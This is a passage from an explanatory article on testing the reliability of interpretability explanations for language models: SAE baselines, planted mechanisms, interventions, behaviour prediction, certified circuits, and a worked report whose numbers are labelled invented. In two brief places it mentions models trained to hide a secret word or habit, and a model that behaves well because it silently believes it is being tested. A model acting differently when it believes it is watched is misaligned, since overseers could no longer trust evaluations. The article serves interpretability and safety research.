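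The second part of this conclusion is better supported than the first. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure, and the headline comparison uses the best baseline for each one. In 30 comparisons across several models and layers, trained SAEs did significantly better on variance explained in all 30, on concept detection in 21 and on editing in 20. Still, many of the differences were small. Someone who didn't know that an SAE with random directions could score 0.69 on concept detection might take that score as evidence of a meaningful feature.

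The first two baselines are also less random than their names suggest, because their encoders could still learn when each feature should be active. Label quality and concept detection depend mainly on when features are active. Even the soft-frozen directions could change during training, since a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to 0.6 (√(1 − 0.8²)) to a direction perpendicular to that starting point.

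The frozen encoder is therefore the more informative baseline for labels. About 30 per cent of its features had label scores above 0.7, even though its weights were random. Among 73,728 features, some will fit almost any given concept by chance. Researchers who present their best examples should first check how good a random encoder's best examples look.

Beating all three baselines would show that training had contributed something, but not that the SAE had found the features the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

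### Planting a known mechanism

A tester can measure an explanation's error directly by building data or a model with a known answer. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features, then counted a direction as recovered if some SAE feature had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

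When all directions were equally common, three of the four SAE types explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, for example, found three out of 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent, which shows that the data contained enough information and that the other types' failure must have come from the methods.

The researchers then made some directions much more common than others, as in real models. All four types explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the directions, and the other types only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common.

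Training an SAE rewards good average reconstruction, and a rare direction contributes little to the average. A new seed would not remove this bias, so SAEs trained with different seeds could agree on the common directions and all miss the same rare ones. A safety team looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour could therefore take little reassurance from agreement between seeds.

The main weakness of planted mechanisms is that they may differ from natural ones. In these data, each direction was active independently of the others, which is unrealistic, and Korznikov and colleagues expect realistic data to be harder. TopK also recovered directions best on a separate benchmark with correlated features, but on real activations its frozen versions performed almost as well as the fully trained one, as happened with other SAE types. Success on artificial data therefore doesn't guarantee success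 on a real model.

A planted mechanism can also be unusually easy to find. Researchers often test explanation tools by training a language model to hide a secret word or an odd habit. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) note in *Would this change your answer?* that such training tends to leave traces unrelated to the prompt. An investigator can succeed by looking in the activations for concepts that appear nowhere in the text. That strategy fails when the cause of a behaviour is an ordinary part of the prompt.

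### Intervening on the named component

An intervention tests an explanation on the real model. If method A gives "refund" an importance of 0.8, the tester can delete the word and measure how far the billing probability falls. A fall of 0.2 would show that method A is wrong, which rerunning the method could not show. For an internal component, the tester changes its activation and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

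The editing test in the table above is an intervention of this kind. The SAE represents the model's activation for "Paris" as a set of feature strengths, and a training procedure selects which of these to replace with those for "Tokyo". After a successful edit, the model outputs Japan as the country Paris is in, but still outputs French as the language people speak there. The score is the average of how well the edit changes the target fact and how well it leaves the others unchanged.

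The soft-frozen SAE did as well on this test as the fully trained one. In a later layer of Gemma-2-2B, even an SAE with completely random directions scored 0.49, compared with 0.51 for the trained SAE. One likely reason is that the procedure can search tens of thousands of features for a combination that works. Success shows that the combination carries the information, but not that any one feature's label is correct. In a stricter test, researchers would use the explanation to choose a component before seeing the results, then compare the effect of changing it with the effect of equally large changes to randomly chosen components.

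Interventions can also miss components that matter, such as the attention heads in GPT-2 small that have backups. The opposite problem occurred in the XOR network, where two different algorithms passed every intervention.

An intervention may even create the effect it seems to find. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* describes a dispute that began when researchers warned that changing an activation can switch on pathways that are normally dormant. An explanation based on the result would misrepresent how the model usually works. Defenders of the method replied that it still let researchers predict and control the model. Both sides may be right, since controlling a model through a pathway doesn't show that the model uses that pathway without the intervention.

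### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

A good explanation should help a person or another model predict what the model will do in a situation they haven't seen. A capable predictor may do well without the explanation, so *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tests the predictor twice. The predictor first sees the original question, the model's answer and a new question, and guesses the model's new answer. It then guesses again with the explanation. If it is right 70 times out of 100 without the explanation and 78 times with it, the explanation raises its accuracy by 8 percentage points.

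Karvonen and colleagues applied this idea to behaviour that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE, searches a language model's responses for something unexpected, then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). For the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed only the inputs, to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in just one of 30, so the misleading names had caused the error.

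The researchers turned such experiments into claims that an edit would change how often a behaviour occurs. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if by at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged how likely each claim was to be true, first from the conversation alone and then with one of three tools that read Gemma's activations: an SAE, an NLA, or an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.

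None of the tools helped Claude tell true claims from false ones, as measured by the probability that it would rate a random true claim above a random false one. Over 1,294 claims and several settings, the tools changed this probability by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. Using GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor gave the same overall result.

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The causal link appeared in the NLA's output for only 0.6 per cent of the claims whose edits changed the behaviour. Generating the descriptions again would not have added this link, however well they agreed.

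Defenders of these tools can argue that the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, which researchers then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four cases in which NLAs had suggested an explanation, including the Russian replies and the planned rhyme. They described each behaviour to older Claude models without giving the cause and asked for five guesses. In every case, the correct cause was among the first three guesses at least 60 per cent of the time. This weakens the defenders' argument, but there were only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers.

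The result also doesn't show that the tools' descriptions were false, because a true description adds nothing if the predictor can work out the same thing from the conversation. The researchers did not let the tools change activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result. Nobody knows how accurate the best possible predictor could have been under these rules.

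Explanations can make a model's behaviour harder to predict. Karvonen and colleagues trained language models to explain their own behaviour and tested whether the explanations helped other models predict it. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they often contained specific, confident predictions that were wrong.

Successful prediction doesn't establish a mechanism. The two XOR algorithms give the same output for every input, so no test of outputs could tell them apart. CHIVE can also only test causes that someone can change by editing a prompt. People most need tools that read activations when no such edit exists, for example to find out whether a model behaved well because it silently believed it was being tested.

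## Deciding what to claim when an explanation fails

A researcher whose explanation fails a fair consistency test can drop the claim, narrow it to the model and prompts tested, state it in less detail, report the whole range of explanations, or look for a more stable method. The best choice depends largely on why the explanations disagreed.

### Changing the claim

Dropping the claim makes sense when agreement between runs is close to chance, or when the claim is about a single item, such as "the decisive word", and reruns produce different ones. The researcher should still publish the failure. Someone who studies twenty behaviours and reports only the two with stable circuits makes the method look better than it is. Barez and colleagues list such selective reporting among the field's main problems.

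Narrowing the claim is appropriate when an explanation fails because the wording changed. If a model uses different circuits for different sentence templates, a claim about one template can hold even though a claim about the whole task doesn't. Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. This can become circular, because the claim cannot fail if a researcher removes every prompt that engages a different circuit. She can avoid this by setting the boundary in advance and testing the claim on new prompts. Narrowing doesn't help when the method gives different explanations for the same prompt under different seeds.

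A coarser claim may be stable when a detailed one isn't. For example, SAEs that disagree about individual features can still share a subspace. But a coarser claim is less informative and needs its own test. Mahale tested statements about GPT-2 small's circuits at three levels of detail. The vaguest had just two possible versions, yet only 72.9 per cent of analyses produced the more common one.

The fourth option is to report a probability distribution over circuits. Méloux and colleagues suggest treating the circuits from resampled data as a first approximation to one. In the simplest version, the researcher lists the share of resamples in which each edge appears. These shares show how consistently the procedure selects an edge, but they are not probabilities that the model uses it. More data will reduce scatter caused by small samples but not scatter caused by non-identifiability. Méloux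 and colleagues also point out that instability alone doesn't prove non-identifiability.

### Building SAEs from recurring or anchored features

Changing a method only to improve agreement can make it consistently wrong. Méloux and colleagues suggest that future circuit searches could penalise edges whose scores vary across prompts. Suppose one edge has an effect of 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest, while another has an effect of 0.4 on all of them. The first has the larger average effect, but a strong penalty would favour the second. The circuit would then be more stable but would leave out a connection that the model uses. A change that improves stability therefore still needs a separate check of faithfulness.

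Gerasimov and colleagues made SAEs more stable by pooling features from several training runs on GPT-2. They merged features whose cosine similarity was at least 0.7, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often, and trained the resulting SAE on about 2 million more tokens. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE.

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Pooled SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.656 | 0.673 |
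| Quality of feature labels | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Removing a misleading association | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Altering one concept selectively | 0.107 | 0.090 |

The last two tests are the most relevant to faithfulness because they change features and measure the effect. The pooled SAE did slightly worse on both. The method also requires training several SAEs, and it discards features that only a few runs found, even useful ones.

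A control experiment supports using recurrence as a filter. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply. Unlike label scores, recurrence therefore distinguished the trained model from the random one.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restrict where dictionary items can lie. In their experiments on image models, TopK SAEs trained with different seeds had an average matched similarity of only about 0.5. They therefore required every dictionary item *d* to be a weighted average of real activations *a*:

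*d* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ

where the weights *w* are not negative and add up to 1. This prevents items from settling in regions far from the data. A relaxed version allows small departures from the average. It kept most of the gain in stability and reconstructed activations about as well as standard SAEs.

Requiring each dictionary item to be a weighted average of activations can exclude a real direction. Suppose a model's activations are (1, 0) without a concept and (1, 1) with it. The concept adds (0, 1), but every weighted average of the two activations has a first coordinate of 1, so no dictionary item can equal (0, 1).

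Besides agreement, Fel and colleagues tested whether dictionaries recovered the directions that separate image classes and whether they could untangle artificial mixtures of images. The relaxed SAEs did better on both benchmarks, which stability alone would not achieve. However, this evidence comes only from image models. Gerasimov and colleagues tried the method on text activations and could not get competitive reconstruction.

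### Scoring edges along the path

Wu and colleagues developed a scoring method called CEAP to make circuit searches more stable. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an edge's value by the average slope. CEAP instead multiplies the slope at each step between the two prompts by the change in the edge's value during that step, then adds the products to get a sum called conductance.

The two methods differ when an edge's value changes unevenly. Here is an example with two steps.

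| | Edge A | Edge B |
|---|---|---|
| Value at start, middle and end | 0, 3, 4 | 0, 1.25, 2.5 |
| Slope in first and second step | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| True effect on output | 3 | 2.5 |
| EAP-IG score | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 2.5 × 1 = 2.5 |
| CEAP score | 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3 | 1.25 + 1.25 = 2.5 |

EAP-IG ranks B above A, although A has the larger effect. Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks edges correctly when the output is a sum of separate contributions, and that EAP-IG sometimes doesn't. The contributions in a real network also interact, so the proof doesn't guarantee that conductance ranks edges correctly there.

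The evaluation of CEAP covered four models and three tasks, with four samples of 1,000 prompts for each comparison. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG. Circuits from the two methods also reproduced the model's behaviour comparably well, so CEAP did not become more stable by choosing irrelevant edges. CEAP is also as efficient as EAP-IG.

Wu and colleagues also tried to reduce the remaining differences between sentence templates by examining models trained to have mostly zero weights, which they hoped would use one circuit for all wordings. Circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks, so the models may just have reused the same components for everything.

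### Certifying circuits against changes in the data

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a mathematical guarantee that a circuit will survive small changes to its dataset. Their procedure works with any circuit search:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with a fixed probability, such as 60 per cent.
2. Run the search on what remains.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component appears.
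4. Include a component if it appears in more than, say, 95 per cent of searches, and rule it out if it is absent from more than 95 per cent. Otherwise, abstain, which also leaves it out of the circuit.

The guarantee holds because a changed example affects only the searches that keep it. With 60 per cent deletion, replacing one image can affect 40 per cent of searches, so a component with more than 95 per cent of the votes will still have more than 55 per cent. Two changes can affect 64 per cent of searches and could overturn the majority. The general formula for the number of changes covered is

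*r* = log(1.5 − *τ*) / log *p*, rounded down

where *τ* is the voting threshold and *p* the deletion probability. Here, *r* is 1. The proof protects the majority vote, not the 95 per cent threshold, so a component that falls to 55 per cent would still drop out of a newly certified circuit.

Certification also made circuits stable across seeds. When Anani and colleagues repeated it with 40 seeds on 100 image classes, the mean Jaccard index was 0.973. They stored each image's scores, which kept the running time to about 2.4 times that of a single search. Another drawback is that certification leaves out contested components, so if two interchangeable components each appear in half the searches, the certified circuit contains neither.

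The researchers measured accuracy alongside stability, but accuracy is a poor guide to faithfulness here. A faithful circuit should reproduce the classifier's mistakes, and these circuits avoided most of them. On ordinary photographs, the full image classifier was right 78 per cent of the time, the uncertified circuits 83 per cent and the certified ones 95 per cent. On photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, the figures were 7, 60 and 94 per cent. Each circuit was also tested only on images of its own class, so a circuit that always answered with that class would have scored 100 per cent.

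The results for GPT-2 small are easier to interpret, because the full model was always right on the standard test prompts. Certified circuits matched it with 38 to 75 per cent fewer edges than uncertified ones. One of these certificates covered 50 changes to a set of 100 prompts, which required randomly deleting 99 per cent of the prompts before each search. That leaves one prompt on average, and more than a third of the time it would leave none. The guarantee would also hold if someone replaced half the prompts with prompts for another task. The model may use the components that survive such a change for many tasks, so a researcher should check what else stops working when she removes them.

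### Proposed pass marks

Méloux and colleagues propose calling a circuit stable if its mean pairwise Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.8 share about 89 per cent of their edges. Researchers whose circuits fall below this threshold should say that the structure may be unreliable. Méloux and colleagues call the threshold tentative and ask for wider discussion.

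Very large circuits and single-edge circuits can easily pass consistency tests, so researchers should report the circuit's size and the agreement expected by chance. Méloux and colleagues also recommend reporting how often the circuit's answers differ from the model's, and how much that rate varies between resamples.

Mahale's rule concerns the statement that a company would file with a regulator. The company lists every analysis that a competent analyst could defend, with a published source for each setting. A fixed program, which can't be a language model, then converts each resulting circuit into a statement. The evidence is "filable" if

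*π** ≥ 1 − *α*

where *π** is the share of analyses that give the most common statement and *α* is the tolerated disagreement. Mahale considers tolerances of 5, 10 and 20 per cent, which require shares of 95, 90 and 80 per cent. The most common statement about GPT-2 small had a share of only 41.1 per cent.

The rule spares the regulator from having to decide which settings are correct. However, a company could add many similar analyses that favour its preferred statement, or write a program that turns every circuit into the same vague sentence. Mahale's 41.1 per cent also leaves out analyses that found no circuit, and counting them would lower the share to 19.6 per cent. Mahale requires companies to report how many analyses they discarded, but doesn't count them against the statement.

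The loosest tolerance also allows a lot of disagreement. If 80 per cent of analyses give one statement and 20 per cent give another, two randomly chosen analyses differ 32 per cent of the time, which is more than the 20 per cent that Mahale elsewhere treats as a serious problem. Like the Jaccard mark, the rule doesn't test whether the statement is true.

### Stability as one part of five

Barez and colleagues propose evaluating claims about a model's internal mechanisms in five ways, none of which is enough by itself.

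| Part | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do importance scores match the effects of interventions? | Correlation between scores and measured effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour does the explanation cover? | Share of inputs on which the components have a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that should not matter? | Agreement across seeds, settings and paraphrases |
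| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific? | Change in performance after removing or isolating them |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Gain in accuracy when people predict the model's behaviour |

For causal validity, let *M* be the model's average performance on the behaviour. The three scores are

necessity = 1 − *M*(components removed) / *M*(full model)

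sufficiency = *M*(only these components active) / *M*(full model)

specificity = |effect on this behaviour| / sum of |effects| on all behaviours tested

The specificity score depends on how many behaviours the researcher tests. Components that affect every tested behaviour equally score 0.33 if she tests three behaviours and 0.1 if she tests ten.

Scores that divide by the model's performance become erratic when that performance is close to zero. Wu and colleagues found individual prompts on which such an error score reached 20, where 0 is perfect. The model had almost no preference between the answers on these prompts, so the division turned a small gap between the circuit's output and the model's into a large score. Reporting the undivided gap as well prevents readers from mistaking such a score for a large error in the circuit's output.

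Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their pass thresholds may lack a theoretical basis, that a full evaluation is expensive, and that results can depend on the task. Studies with human participants are especially slow and costly. A researcher who can't afford all five parts of the evaluation can say which ones she skipped and leave out any claim that depends on them.

### A worked report

Suppose the analyst with the email-sorting model searches for a circuit and drafts the claim "The model sends refund emails to billing through a circuit of 40 connections." Her report follows the five steps that Barez and colleagues recommend. All the numbers in this example are invented.

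She first limits the report to version 3 of the model and its preference for "billing" over "technical support", measured as a logit difference. The test emails, all in English, are requests, complaints and questions. Before seeing any results, she sets her pass marks at a Jaccard index of 0.8 over 100 resamples and 80 per cent agreement across defensible analyses.

Next, she chooses a baseline of random connections, matched to the circuit in number and layer. She then runs EAP-IG on 100 resamples of the emails.

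| Emails | Mean Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| All three kinds together | 0.62 |
| Requests ("Please refund me") | 0.86 |
| Complaints ("You charged me twice") | 0.84 |
| Questions ("Can I get my money back?") | 0.55 |

The draft claim fails, so she narrows it to requests and complaints. The circuits for the two share 33 of their 40 connections. She keeps the 28 that appear in at least 95 per cent of resamples for both, then runs the fourth step, the five-part evaluation, on new emails.

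| Part | Result |
|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Estimated and measured effects correlate at 0.78. |
| Completeness | Removing the 28 connections clearly weakens the preference for billing on 88 per cent of emails. |
| Stability | Repeating the whole procedure gives 27 connections, 26 of them the same (Jaccard index 0.90). |
| Causal validity | Removing the connections cuts the preference from 4.0 to 1.0 (necessity 0.75). Keeping only them leaves 3.3 (sufficiency 0.83). Specificity is 0.75 across three sorting decisions. |
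| Human interpretability | Engineers predict the model's choice 64 per cent of the time without the explanation and 66 per cent with it, a difference within the margin of error. |

Removing random connections cuts the preference by at most 0.2, so the causal result is well above the baseline.

She also repeats the analysis with 30 defensible combinations of settings. Two yield no circuit, and 25 yield a circuit mostly in the last third of the layers. That is 89 per cent of the circuits found and 83 per cent of all the analyses, so the claim about layers passes her 80 per cent threshold either way. Random circuits of the same sizes lie mostly in the last third only 40 per cent of the time. The exact connections vary much more, with a mean Jaccard index of 0.31 across settings. She can therefore report the location without naming a method, but has to specify EAP-IG and its settings when she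 lists the connections.

For the fifth step, she reports all these results, including the failures, and replaces her draft with this claim:

> For English refund requests and complaints like those tested, the circuit behind the preference for billing over technical support in version 3 of the email model lies mostly in the last third of the layers. EAP-IG with default settings identified 28 connections that contribute to the preference. Removing them cut the preference by 75 per cent, and keeping only them preserved 83 per cent of it. Other settings select different connections, so this may not be the only set that works. The circuit for refund questions was unstable, and retrained versions of the model are untested. The explanation did not measurably help engineers predict the model's choices.
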